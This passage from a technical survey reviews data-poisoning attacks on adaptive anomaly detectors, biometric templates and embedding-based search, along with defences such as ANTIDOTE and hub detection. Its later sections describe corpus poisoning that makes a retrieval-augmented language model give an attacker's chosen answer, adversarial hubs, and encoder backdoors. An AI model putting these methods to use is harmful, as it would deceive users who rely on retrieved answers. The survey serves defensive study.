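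*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a fuller study, compared attackers with different knowledge. An uninformed attacker added chaff at random times and did worst. A locally informed attacker watched the traffic entering at his own node and added chaff when it was above average, with more chaff the busier it was. With 10% extra traffic, he raised the false negative rate from 3.67% to 28%; the 2008 figure for this scheme was 24%. His advantage over the uninformed attacker fits the calculation above, since his chaff rises and falls with existing traffic.

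An attacker who knew all current and future traffic, and could inject chaff anywhere, reached 38% with the same 10%, and exceeded 90% with about 30%. The calculation showed that he does best by adding chaff only along the route he wants to use, even though the busiest routes dominate the leading directions. It relies on an approximation that real traffic doesn't satisfy, so the result is a useful guide rather than a proof.

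Rubinstein and colleagues chose the pair of weeks in which PCA missed the fewest floods, so the test conditions were favourable to the detector. They also inserted artificial floods of a single size, so the percentages don't apply to smaller or larger ones. They point out that an attacker with a 28% chance of evading detection in each five-minute period could try again. But the other 72% of attempts raise an alarm, so retrying works only if nobody responds to the first one.

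With 20% chaff, the detector's average curve of detections against false alarms was already close to that of random guessing, so changing the threshold would have helped little. Rubinstein and colleagues had found in 2008 that using more than four directions did not help either. Each added direction enlarges what counts as normal, so adding more is unlikely to stop an attacker who is trying to add one.

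### Raising the volume week by week

A sudden rise in traffic may trigger alarms. The detector retrains every week under an acceptance rule, so a gradual attacker starts with little chaff and adds more each week. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes this as a tradeoff between the attack's duration and the amount of chaff.

When average traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the chance of evasion reached 50% after three weeks. With 15% growth, it passed 70% in the same time, but the detector initially rejected much of the chaff. The rejection rate fell only after about a month, when enough chaff had entered the training data. With growth of 1%, 2% or 5%, the rejection rate stayed near 5%.

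The saving in traffic is less clear than the papers suggest. Three rises of 5% leave the links carrying about 16% more than before, while an attacker who poisoned a single week needed roughly 18% more to reach the same 50%. The gradual attacker also sends chaff in the earlier weeks, so his total may well be larger. His real gain on this reading is that each week looks much like the last. (Nelson later described a schedule in which the chaff itself, not the total traffic, grows by a fixed factor each week. The total then depends on the initial amount.)

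Rubinstein and colleagues also ran the gradual attack on simulated traffic that didn't drift from week to week. They had tried six months of real traffic, but it changed so much that PCA didn't work consistently even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is the easy case, so failing there is strong evidence of a flaw. This is a fair criticism of the detector, but an operator can't use the result to predict how long the attack would take on a network whose own traffic keeps rotating the subspace.

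### ANTIDOTE replaces the variance

ANTIDOTE, the defence in the 2009 paper, replaces the parts of the method that large values influence most. It centres the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all measurements, instead of the mean. It then looks for the direction along which the data have the largest median absolute deviation (MAD), instead of the largest variance. For projections $r_1, \dots, r_n$ onto a direction,

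$$\text{MAD} = 1.486 \cdot \text{median}_i\,\bigl|\,r_i - \text{median}_j\, r_j\,\bigr|$$

The factor 1.486 makes the MAD agree with the standard deviation on Gaussian data. If the projections are the nine whole numbers from −4 to 4, the standard deviation is 2.7 and the MAD is 3.0. Changing the 4 to 100 raises the standard deviation to 33.6 but leaves the MAD unchanged.

The best direction generally can't be found both exactly and efficiently, so ANTIDOTE uses an approximate method called PCA-GRID. It tries a grid of angles between its current best direction and each coordinate axis, then repeats the search with a finer grid. It then removes the component along that direction from the data and searches for the next direction.

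ANTIDOTE also needed a different threshold. The usual threshold assumes that remainders follow a Gaussian distribution, but the real ones had longer tails. With PCA-GRID, it badly underestimated their spread and would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, using the median and MAD of the squared remainders.

According to Rubinstein and colleagues, ANTIDOTE greatly reduced the attacker's gains, and on clean data its two error rates differed insignificantly from PCA's. In one illustration, 35% poisoning by the all-knowing attacker turned PCA's leading direction sharply towards the target route, but the robust direction moved noticeably less. Nelson reports the same pattern with 10% locally informed chaff, which significantly reduced PCA's ability to separate floods from normal traffic but only slightly affected ANTIDOTE's.

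The gain also varied between routes. Nelson found that two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently had small residuals under PCA, which made evasion easy. Under PCA-GRID, almost all routes had large residuals, although one route at Washington was moderately vulnerable under both methods.

The protection depends on how the chaff is spread across measurements. If an attacker adds Gaussian noise to every measurement in the two-link example, the MAD equals the standard deviation in every direction, so the robust leading direction turns at the same point, $v = 3$. ANTIDOTE has an advantage when a minority of measurements carry most of the added variance, as with chaff that grows steeply at busy times. An attacker who knows about the MAD can spread his chaff more evenly, but he then loses some of the variance he gained by concentrating it.

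### Accidents that turn a subspace

Legitimate events can also change the leading directions. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues analysed a week of traffic from Abilene and from Géant, a European research network, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, and concluded that PCA is difficult to tune in practice. Rubinstein and colleagues credit them with showing that routing outages can contaminate the normal subspace. An outage sends traffic over unusual links, which adds variance as chaff does.

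But an accident rarely helps a particular attacker. With 54 links and four normal directions, 50 directions remain. If an outage adds variance along a random one of these, on average only 2% of that variance lies along any given route within the remaining space. If an attacker adds chaff to the chosen route, all of the added variance in that space lies along the route. Real outages follow the layout of the network, so their directions aren't random, but they still target the attacker's route much less precisely than chaff does.

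*Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes PCA as sensitive to noisy training samples and lists robust PCA and robust support vector machines as responses. Results on noisy data are therefore relevant to poisoning, but they usually show how a detector performs under accidental errors rather than deliberate ones.

In *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (2018), Madani and Vlajic tested an autoencoder that was retrained using its own classifications. They first trained it on 812,814 normal network records, then used it to classify a mixture of normal records and attacks. They added the records it confidently classified as normal to the training data for the next round, so any attacks among them contaminated the next model. False alarms also did harm by excluding useful normal records.

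They found that the autoencoder's sensitivity stayed more stable over successive rounds than that of a PCA-based classifier. This is encouraging for operators who worry about missed attacks entering the training data. But the attacks came from a standard dataset and were not designed to change the model. The same is true of the contamination that Kim and colleagues measured.

### Two studies of a water treatment plant

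The geometry of PCA carries over to a linear autoencoder, but not directly to one with non-linear layers. Suppose a tank's water level and inflow normally rise and fall together. An autoencoder can learn this relation, and it will then reconstruct a false level reading poorly because the reading doesn't match the inflow. To hide the false reading, an attacker has to train the network to associate the same inflow with a different level as well, without worsening its reconstruction of clean data.

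Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested gradual poisoning on SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore used for security research. Their attacker had taken over a sensor and knew everything about the detector, including its weights. The attacker could send any reading, but the plant's controller received the same false values as the detector. The detector raised an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeded 0.2 on data scaled from 0 to 1, and it retrained only on data that caused no alarm.

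They tried two ways of choosing the poison. Interpolation moves the sensor's signal from an accepted pattern towards the planned false reading, in the largest steps the detector accepts. Back-gradient optimisation estimates how a small change to the poison would alter the trained weights, and so whether the detector would reconstruct the planned attack more accurately. It does this by running the training process backwards, which is slow.

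On a simple artificial wave running from −1 to 1, both methods could hide a change of up to 0.4, but they needed more poisoned samples than there were clean samples in the training set. Larger changes triggered alarms on either the poison or clean data. When the detector worked on short overlapping stretches of signal, as industrial detectors commonly do, neither method could hide any significant attack that pushed the wave above its normal peak.

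Kravchik and Shabtai considered ten recorded attacks on the plant. Most involved readings far outside the normal range, and none succeeded at full size. Four succeeded after they reduced the size of the false readings, but one of these needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked the three that needed poison, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 blocked the fourth. The researchers concluded that such detectors are very hard to manipulate.

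A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) used the same plant and the same two methods but reported successful poisoning.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Controls a sensor and knows the detector fully | The same |
| Attacks | Ten, as the plant recorded them | Seven of those ten, simulated by altering clean recordings |
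| Sensors in each model | Two, with four in a further check | Three or four |
| Limit on the network's output | None described | Between −1 and 1, for data from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.2, with 0.1 in a further check | 0.2, but 0.1 for three of the attacks |
| Outcome | No full-size attack hidden | Interpolation hid six of seven at every sequence length tested |

The sequence length is the number of consecutive measurements the autoencoder reconstructs together. The seventh attack, a slow false drop in a tank's water level, succeeded only at a length of two. Back-gradient optimisation did slightly worse, hiding four of the seven attacks at every length.

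The attacker had the same knowledge and powers in 2020 and 2021, so these can't explain the reversal. The extra sensors can't explain it either, because a model with four sensors resisted two attacks on the first tank in 2020, even after the researchers had reduced the attacks, while both attacks succeeded against the 2021 model with the same four sensors. The lower threshold had also stopped an attack on another tank in 2020, but interpolation hid a version of that attack at the same threshold in 2021.

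That leaves the attack data and the details of the network and its training. The choice of attacks probably accounts for much of the difference. The 2021 study left out three attacks, including two on a flow sensor whose false readings were more than 20 times the width of the normal range. It also applied the false readings to clean training recordings, because the researchers didn't know what the sensors would have shown without the recorded attacks. This leaves the other sensors' readings exactly as they were in training, so only one signal is inconsistent, whereas a recorded attack can also disturb the rest of the plant. Neither study reran its attacks with the other's set-up, so this explanation remains untested.

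The tests on artificial waves are also hard to compare directly. In 2021, the largest hidden change was 0.9 on a wave ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. The wave was half as tall as before but the threshold was still 0.2, so the detector tolerated twice the error relative to the signal.

The successful attacks on waves also required a lot of poisoned data. The clean training set was as long as ten poisoned samples, and hiding a change of 0.9 took between 12 and 85 poisoned samples, depending on the sequence length, so poison made up 55–89% of the combined data. In the web-traffic study, an attacker targeting a centroid detector needed only 5–15%, but he had to compete with other people's requests. Someone who controls a sensor supplies all of its new readings, so only the stored clean data counteract him. Kravchik and colleagues found that, with unlimited time, he could make the model accept any attack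 that the output limit allowed. They add that normal drift in the plant or an observant operator would probably interfere first.

Three defences made the attack harder. The simplest was a lower threshold. On the SWaT data, the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, so the 0.2 used in the tests was four times as high as necessary. Longer sequences also helped, but reduced the detector's F1 score from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The third defence runs two autoencoders in parallel, one with sequences of length 2 and the other with length 22, and raises an alarm if either does. The attacker needed 62 samples to hide a change of 0.5 in an artificial wave from both autoencoders, compared with 8 for the first alone and 5 for the second alone.

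Both studies used stored data rather than a running plant, where the controller would react to each poisoned reading. If a poisoned reading shows a slightly low water level, for instance, the controller may let in more water, and the other sensors will register the change. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended*, a longer version of the 2021 study, examines attacks on a system that actively counters them. It also examines whether poison made for one detector works on another, which matters because few attackers would know the target detector's exact weights.

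### One-class SVMs, isolation forests and deep one-class models

Other detectors respond to poison in their own ways. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training data, usually with a kernel. The operator chooses a limit $q$ on the share of training points that may fall outside. If the attacker supplies a larger share ν, then injected points that make up at least

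$$\nu - q$$

of the training data must end up inside. With $q = 1\%$ and $\nu = 3\%$, at least two thirds of the poison becomes normal. Accidental errors of the same number tend to be scattered, so they open small gaps in many places. An attacker can put all his points around the intrusion he wants to hide.

This calculation assumes the points reach the training set. An acceptance rule would keep out a distant group of points and force the attacker to approach in steps, as with the centroid. *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* (Zhang, Cushing and Grosso, 2022) considers how to protect intrusion detectors of this type.

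An isolation forest builds many trees that split the data at random, and gives high scores to points that it can isolate in few splits. Each tree usually uses a small random sample, often 256 points. A single stray point rarely enters a given sample, so it has little influence. A group of injected points makes up, on average, the same share of each sample as of the whole dataset, so at $\nu = 5\%$ a sample of 256 contains about 13 of them.

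Suppose a tree would normally isolate an intrusion in three splits. If those 13 points surround the intrusion, the tree needs about four more splits to separate them, which lowers the anomaly score from roughly 0.82 to 0.61 on the standard scale from 0 to 1. The attacker doesn't need to change any existing data, and averaging over more trees doesn't remove the effect because the group appears in nearly all of them.

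Deep one-class models such as deepSVDD train an encoder to place normal data close to a fixed centre. The centre doesn't move, but poison can teach the encoder to map the attacker's region closer to it. Training minimises the squared distance, so the pull of each point is proportional to its distance from the centre. If 95% of the points lie at a distance of 0.1 and the attacker's 5% lie at 1, his points supply about a third of the total pull:

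$$\frac{0.05 \cdot 1}{0.05 \cdot 1 + 0.95 \cdot 0.1} \approx 34\%$$

How far this moves the boundary depends on whether the encoder can bring the attacker's points inward without moving the others. The centroid bounds don't cover this case. These calculations show where each method is vulnerable, but they can't replace attack experiments on a trained detector.

### Detectors that learn across many computers

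In federated learning, many computers (the clients) each train on their own data and send the results to a central server, which combines them into one model. A company can use this to build an intrusion detector without collecting everyone's logs. Because the server never receives the individual data points, it can't apply the acceptance rule to them.

An attacker who controls a client can either feed it poisoned data and let it train normally, or send the server made-up results. The second option is much more powerful if the server takes a plain average. Suppose the attacker controls one of 100 clients and reports a threshold of 505, while the other 99 report 5. The combined threshold doubles from 5 to 10.

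The security company F-Secure (2020) studied such attacks, and ways to mitigate them, for statistical detectors that set a threshold on how common an event is. *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a detector that records how often one program starts another, using data from many computers. A web browser often opens a PDF reader, for example, while other combinations are rare enough to be suspicious. The company compared its own method for detecting poisoning with several existing defences for distributed and federated learning.

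For a detector like this, the attacker's influence depends heavily on what the server counts. Suppose 1,000 computers each report 1,000 program launches a day, and the detector flags any combination that makes up less than one in 10,000 launches. A combination then needs 100 of the day's million launches to avoid being flagged, and a single compromised computer can supply all of them. If the server instead counts how many computers have reported the combination and requires 1% of them, the attacker needs ten computers.

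Honest clients can also send unusual results. When one office installs new accounting software, its computers report combinations that no other office reports. Under the second rule, these combinations stay suspicious until ten computers use the software, so the protection against a single attacker also delays learning about legitimate changes in a small office.

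## Injection into systems built on embeddings

An attacker who sends extra traffic over a network link knows fairly exactly how it will change the detector's input, because the detector works on traffic volumes. In a system built on embeddings, the detector works on the encoder's output, and the attacker usually controls only the input. A simple detector of this kind accepts the inputs

$$\{x : \|E(x) - c\| \le r\}$$

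where $E$ is the encoder, $c$ is the centroid of some stored embeddings and $r$ is a threshold.

The attacker can add records, which changes the stored vectors. If the operator recomputes $c$ or $r$ from those vectors, the boundary moves too. The attacker can also poison the encoder's training data, which changes $E$. In that case $c$ and $r$ stay the same, but the encoder maps some inputs to different vectors.

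A search engine over embeddings usually returns the $k$ stored records closest to the query and has no threshold for an attacker to shift. An added record is returned if it lies closer to the query than the $k$-th closest existing record. Its effect is not averaged with that of other records, so the injected share ν can be tiny.

### Which vectors real inputs can reach

The bounds on dragging a centroid assume the attacker can place a point anywhere inside the sphere, but an encoder maps real inputs to only part of the embedding space. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured this for ImageBind, an encoder that puts texts, images and sounds into a shared space. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In their measurements, it averaged 0.219 between texts and 0.292 between images,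 but only 0.014 between a random image and the texts. So texts and images occupy separate regions, although training pulls matching pairs together.

An attacker may want a single image whose embedding is close to those of as many text queries as possible. The ideal vector points towards the average of the query embeddings and has an average similarity of 0.454 to the queries. Zhang and colleagues reached 0.392 by slightly altering the pixels of ordinary images. A vector's average similarity to the queries is proportional to its cosine with the ideal direction, so their images got within about 30 degrees of it ($0.392/0.454 \approx 0.86$). This was close enough for the attack to work, because unaltered images had an average similarity of only 0.311 to their own captions.

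Text embeddings are harder to steer than image embeddings because text changes by whole words or word fragments, while pixels can change by small amounts. Real inputs are also spread unevenly across the region of embedding space they occupy. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) looked at strangers' faces that a face recognition system wrongly accepts as a given user. The embeddings of these faces don't surround the user's stored vector evenly, so averaging many of them doesn't recover it.

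### Hubness

Some vectors are among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of others. This effect, called hubness, gets stronger as the number of dimensions grows.

If the $d$ coordinates of each point are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, the squared distance between two points averages $2d$, while the squared distance from the centre to a point averages $d$. In two dimensions this hardly matters, because a query in a large collection nearly always has a stored point very close to it. With $d = 512$, the squared distance between two random points is about 1,024, and the closest of a million stored points is typically at a squared distance of nearly 800 from a query. A record at the centre would be at a squared distance of about 512, so it would be the nearest neighbour of almost every query.

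Random points in such a space almost never fall at the centre. Natural hubs are records that happen to be somewhat more central than the rest. Real embeddings form clusters, so they don't follow the Gaussian model closely. In a test that used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 images, each image was the top result for five captions on average, and the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102.

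Some hubs are relevant to the many queries that retrieve them. *NeighborRetr* (2025) separates these good hubs from bad ones and trains the encoder to favour them. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) studies the opposite problem, "blind spots", which are content that searches rarely find because of where the encoder placed it.

### Walking a face template towards someone else

A biometric system computes a template for each user from a few samples and compares every new sample with it. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) describes how learning, fatigue and surroundings change the way a person types until a fixed template no longer fits. Some systems, such as Apple's Face ID, therefore add newly accepted samples to the template. This applies the acceptance rule to a cluster that is supposed to contain one person. An attacker can submit samples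 that lie between the user's face and his own, moving the boundary until it includes him.

*Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) first demonstrated this on a face verification system that is now very dated. The system compressed images with PCA and stored the mean of ten images per user. The simulated attacker knew everything about the system, and no legitimate samples arrived during the attack. The attacker could also produce an image for almost any vector, because PCA is linear and a vector can be turned back into a face and printed.

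The researchers tried all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim among 40 people. With the average-out rule, most attacks replaced the victim's centroid with the attacker's after 10 to 20 samples. For a window of ten, this implies that the two centroids started one to two radii apart. At those distances, a growing memory would need about 17 to 64 samples, and the measured numbers were indeed much higher than with the average-out rule.

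An attacker can benefit without completing the poisoning. With the average-out rule, five samples raised the rate at which the system accepted the attacker's real face from about 1% to between 10% and 20%, while the victim noticed almost nothing. After ten samples, the rate approached 50% for most victims, but the system had also begun to reject many of the victims.

A strict update threshold didn't prevent the attack. When Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so that no impostor in their validation data passed, the attacker had to take smaller steps, but most legitimate users never triggered an update, which removed most of the benefit of adapting. A follow-up, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013), extended the attack to several templates per user, other matching methods and less knowledgeable attackers.

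Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, tested neural encoders and gave the attacker much less. He knew the encoder but not the template, had one photograph of the victim and could only present himself to the camera, wearing coloured glasses that shifted his embedding. (The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, so the result for real glasses may be worse.) Each template started with ten images and kept everything it accepted. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photographs without the glasses. The ranges cover three encoders, with 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim for each:

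| How the system compares a new face | After 1 sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centroid | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The same, with recent images weighted more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| One-class SVM | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Distance to the closest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The first row fits the centroid theory well. When ten images are stored, injecting three more moves the centroid by at most 0.25 radii, and injecting ten moves it by at most 0.67. FaceNet, one of the encoders, produces vectors of length one, so unrelated faces are roughly 1.4 apart, and the acceptance radius was 0.96. The attacker therefore starts about 1.5 radii from the centroid and needs to move it by about half a radius, which is possible with ten samples but not with three.

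The last row is much worse because nothing is averaged. Each accepted image adds a full-size sphere around itself, so a single image can push the boundary out by up to one radius, no matter how many images of the victim the template contains.

When the attacker had to use a different encoder from the system's, his success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. In most failures, he never produced a sample that the system accepted. His main difficulty was reaching the right part of the embedding space, and once there he rarely needed more samples than he had.

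False rejections of the victim hardly rose, so the false-alarm reset that Kloft and Laskov proposed would seldom trigger. Lovisotto and colleagues instead compared the directions of successive updates. If $\Delta_i$ is the vector from sample $i$ to the centroid, they computed

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_{i+1}}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_{i+1}\|}$$

and flagged pairs that pointed in nearly the same direction. With the threshold set so that both error rates were equal, the rates were 4–8% for changes in age, pose or facial hair, and 11–15% when the legitimate user put on glasses or sunglasses. With the centroid matcher, the rule caught more than 99% of attacks at the second sample, when the system still accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time.

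The rule needs a second sample before it can make a comparison. That is too late for a system that compares faces with the closest stored image, where one sample was enough for 38–61% of attackers.

More recent work weakens the assumption that the template stays secret. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) reports reconstructing protected templates from accept and reject decisions alone. The method in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* needs about 10,000 attempts for a 512-dimensional embedding, plus the attempts needed to get a first false match. A limit on failed attempts would stop this, such as a phone asking for a PIN after five failures. An attacker who has recovered the template could choose poisoning samples more precisely, but may no longer need to poison the system.

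### Passages inserted into a search corpus

A dense retriever encodes text queries and passages as embeddings and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes its answer from those passages. Anyone who can edit a wiki or post in a forum that the system indexes can add a passage.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, grouped training queries with *k*-means and used the encoder's gradients to find one passage per group that was similar to all its queries. They then added these passages to a corpus of 2.6 million and tested new queries. The table gives the percentage of queries for which at least one injected passage appeared in the top 20:

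| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained without labels | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on labelled search data | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

Fifty passages are 0.002% of the corpus. With 500 passages, still under 0.02%, the attack affected at least half the queries on each of these retrievers.

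This attack places some points near many queries without changing the encoder, the other passages or any boundary. The limit $\nu/(1-\nu)$ on a centroid's displacement doesn't apply, because the other 2.6 million passages don't offset the new ones as they would in an average. The existing passages only compete with the new ones in the ranking, and most are irrelevant to any given query. These retrievers also score by dot product, which favors long vectors as well as ones aligned with the query. This may partly explain why a single passage could dominate Contriever's results.

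The passages were mostly gibberish. When Zhong and colleagues made each begin with a fixed sentence of misinformation, success on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. Passages written for Contriever worked on other topics, including financial questions (94.1%), but not on other encoders. The success rate was below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever. The passages had no effect on BM25, which matches keywords instead of embeddings.

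*PoisonedRAG* (2024) targeted particular questions. The attacker had no access to the retriever's internals, but adding five texts per question to 2.7 million clean ones made the language model give the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. Each text only has to lie near one known question, which is much easier than lying near thousands of unknown ones. If the model is given five passages per question, all five can be the attacker's. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

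Later papers have tested how far these findings depend on what the attacker knows. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong and colleagues assumed access to a complete set of training queries. Keeping the encoder secret protects less than their transfer results suggest, because an attacker can query it directly. *TROPT* (2026) did this with a commercial OpenAI encoder available only through an API. It reports that ten passages in a corpus of about eight million put the attacker's content in the results for most queries about one concept, Harry Potter.

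*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) warns that an attack built on a poor stand-in for the target encoder can make the target look much safer than it is. Retrieval is also only the first stage in many products, which may split documents into chunks and re-sort the results with a second model. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes passages designed to survive both steps.

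### Hubs made on purpose

An image close to the average query, like those described above, is an artificial hub. Zhang and colleagues made each one using only 100 captions. On average, one altered image among 5,000 (0.02% of the collection) became the top result for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, about 200 times as many as the strongest natural hub. The correct image came first for only 10.9% of captions, down from 48.4%. It still appeared in the top ten almost as often as before (79.8% instead of 81.0%), because the hub takes up only one place. Like the insertion of passages, this attack places a point near queries without moving any boundary.

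Image-to-image search was harder to attack. Images lie much closer to each other, on average, than to a random text, so a hub must be closer to the query to outrank them. With one encoder, the hub was the top result for only 4.1% of queries. It reached the top ten for 90.7%, but this is easier in a collection of only 200 images.

Existing methods against natural hubs lower the scores of records that match too many typical queries. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these, querybank normalisation, on hubs with different targets. The table shows how often each hub was the top result for its target queries:

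| Target of the hub | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Captions containing a chosen word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Captions in a chosen cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% |

The method treats a hub for one topic as an ordinary item because few typical queries retrieve it. The version that stopped the universal hubs also requires new calculations whenever the collection changes, which would take a great deal of computation for a large site.

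When the attacker had no access to the target encoder's internals, the attack's success depended heavily on which encoder was targeted. Hubs made on other encoders were the top result for about 77% of captions on ImageBind but only 0.2% on AudioCLIP. Hubs made by querying the target up to 100,000 times were the top result for at most 5%.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for hubs, which are records that come up for unusually many queries. It runs thousands of sample queries, counts how often each record comes up and ranks the outliers using the median and median absolute deviation. In two image collections of about 5,000 records with ten planted hubs each, the ten highest-ranked records included nine of the hubs, and the top twenty included all of them. Hubs aimed at one topic were missing from a short list of top-ranked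 records when other records were popular across all topics, but scanning that topic separately found every one.

The counting method works as long as hubs are rare. Its ROC-AUC was 1.00 on all five collections when hubs made up at most 2% of the records. At 30%, the average fell to 0.82, and the score on a collection of computer code fell to 0.62.

These results probably overstate how well the tool works. Habler and colleagues optimised their hubs directly as vectors, so the hubs could lie where no real image or text would, and a less extreme hub might be harder to detect. They also report a wide gap between the planted hubs' scores and those of a million clean web passages, but the hubs came from the small collections, so this isn't a test on one million records. They leave attackers who know about the tool for future work.

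### Poisoning the encoder

An attacker who poisons the encoder's training data needs no access to the stored records. Contrastive learning, a common way to train encoders, pulls together the embeddings of matching pairs, such as an image and its caption, and pushes other pairs apart. The pairs often come straight from the web. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) argue that this makes poisoning much more practical, because earlier attacks usually had to get poisoned examples into curated data.

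Researchers studied both targeted poisoning, which changes how a model treats one particular input, and backdoors, which work on any input carrying a trigger such as a small visual mark. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that they needed to poison less than 0.1% of the training data to create a backdoor. Classifiers built on the resulting encoder then assigned images with the trigger to a category the attacker chose.

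In an anomaly detector, such a backdoor would leave $c$ and $r$, and therefore the sphere in embedding space, unchanged, but any input with the trigger may land inside the sphere. The boundary would therefore move in input space. Inputs without the trigger would score as before, so the false positive rate α would not reveal the backdoor. In a search engine, the same backdoor would place records with the trigger near chosen queries.

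Poisoning a small share of the training data isn't always enough. *MASTERKEY* (2023) attacked encoders for speaker verification. With one architecture, the attack failed completely when fewer than 75% of the speakers in the training data had poisoned recordings, but the proportion made little difference with two others. The review describes later work that optimises the trigger and extends the attack to federated training and to graphs. It concludes that defences need to examine the embeddings, because there are no labels to check for errors.

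### Poisoned batches during test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation can help a model cope with drift, but it also lets one user's inputs affect another's results. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) showed that a small set of malicious test inputs can change a classifier's predictions for harmless inputs processed alongside them.

One route is through normalisation. Many networks subtract a mean from each internal value and divide by a standard deviation, and some adaptation methods recompute both from the current batch. Suppose the harmless values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker supplies 5% of the batch, all with the value 10. The batch mean rises to 0.5 and its standard deviation to about 2.4, so a harmless value of 2 becomes

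$$\frac{2 - 0.5}{2.4} \approx 0.6$$

The attacker hasn't touched that input, but the network now treats it as much more ordinary. The attack needs only a single batch, so the attacker doesn't have to wait, and the effect ends with the next batch unless the method also updates weights. The attack moves boundaries because it changes how the network encodes everyone's inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating the statistics robustly and starting from a model already trained to resist adversarial inputs.

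Attacks on test-time adaptation may be less of a threat in practice. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as the attacker being able to see other users' inputs. They designed an attack that works without those assumptions and concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than previously believed.

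Both studies concern classifiers. The adaptive anomaly detectors described earlier are vulnerable in a different way. The method of Kim and colleagues learns from apparent false alarms, so an attacker who can imitate a common false alarm could get the detector to flag his input, treat it as a false alarm and then learn from it. The detector would then be more likely to miss his next input.

### Replacing the encoder

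When operators replace an encoder, every embedding changes at once, even though the inputs stay the same. This is the most abrupt shift such a system can go through, and it happens without an attacker, usually because a better encoder has come out.

Suppose the new encoder gives the same embeddings as the old one, but with the whole space randomly rotated. The distances between embeddings don't change, so the new encoder is exactly as good. But the cosine similarity between a new embedding and an old stored one is typically within 0.05 of 0 in 512 dimensions. The system therefore fails to recognize almost all legitimate users, and α jumps to nearly 100%.

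The operator therefore has to re-encode all the stored records, which requires the original images or texts. If a company kept only the embeddings, its users have to enrol again. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) uses this incompatibility as a security feature. If someone steals a user's face template, the operator assigns the user a different encoder and computes a new template, so the stolen one stops working.

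An operator who changes encoders needs to reset the threshold as well as encode the records again, because encoders differ in how far apart they place inputs. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the best distance threshold for the centroid matcher was 0.959 with FaceNet, 0.923 with ResNet-50 and 0.590 with VGG16. Keeping 0.590 after moving from VGG16 to FaceNet would cause the system to reject many legitimate users, and keeping 0.959 after the opposite move would cause it to accept many strangers. The new threshold also has to be set from data, and an attacker with samples in that data can influence the boundary without having to move it in small steps.

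Replacing the encoder can also make some poison ineffective. Poisoned passages written for one version of Contriever almost never worked on the other, so a new encoder would probably stop them working, at least until the attacker adapts. Replacement helps less with a poisoned face template. Once the system accepts the attacker without his glasses, it starts adding ordinary photographs of him to the template, and any good encoder will match him to those.

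## Whether slow poisoning can be told apart from honest drift

In the ticket-shop example, a crowd of fans and an attacker's hired machines could send the same requests, and the detector would update in the same way. A general argument extends this to every unsupervised detector that keeps learning:

1. The detector receives only the inputs.
2. An attacker can send inputs that a harmless change could also have produced.
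3. If two causes produce identical inputs, no test on those inputs can separate them.
4. An attacker can therefore steer any detector that follows every such change.

The argument is valid for any detection algorithm, however sophisticated. But its premises describe an extreme case that neither real operators nor real attackers match.

### What operators know besides the inputs

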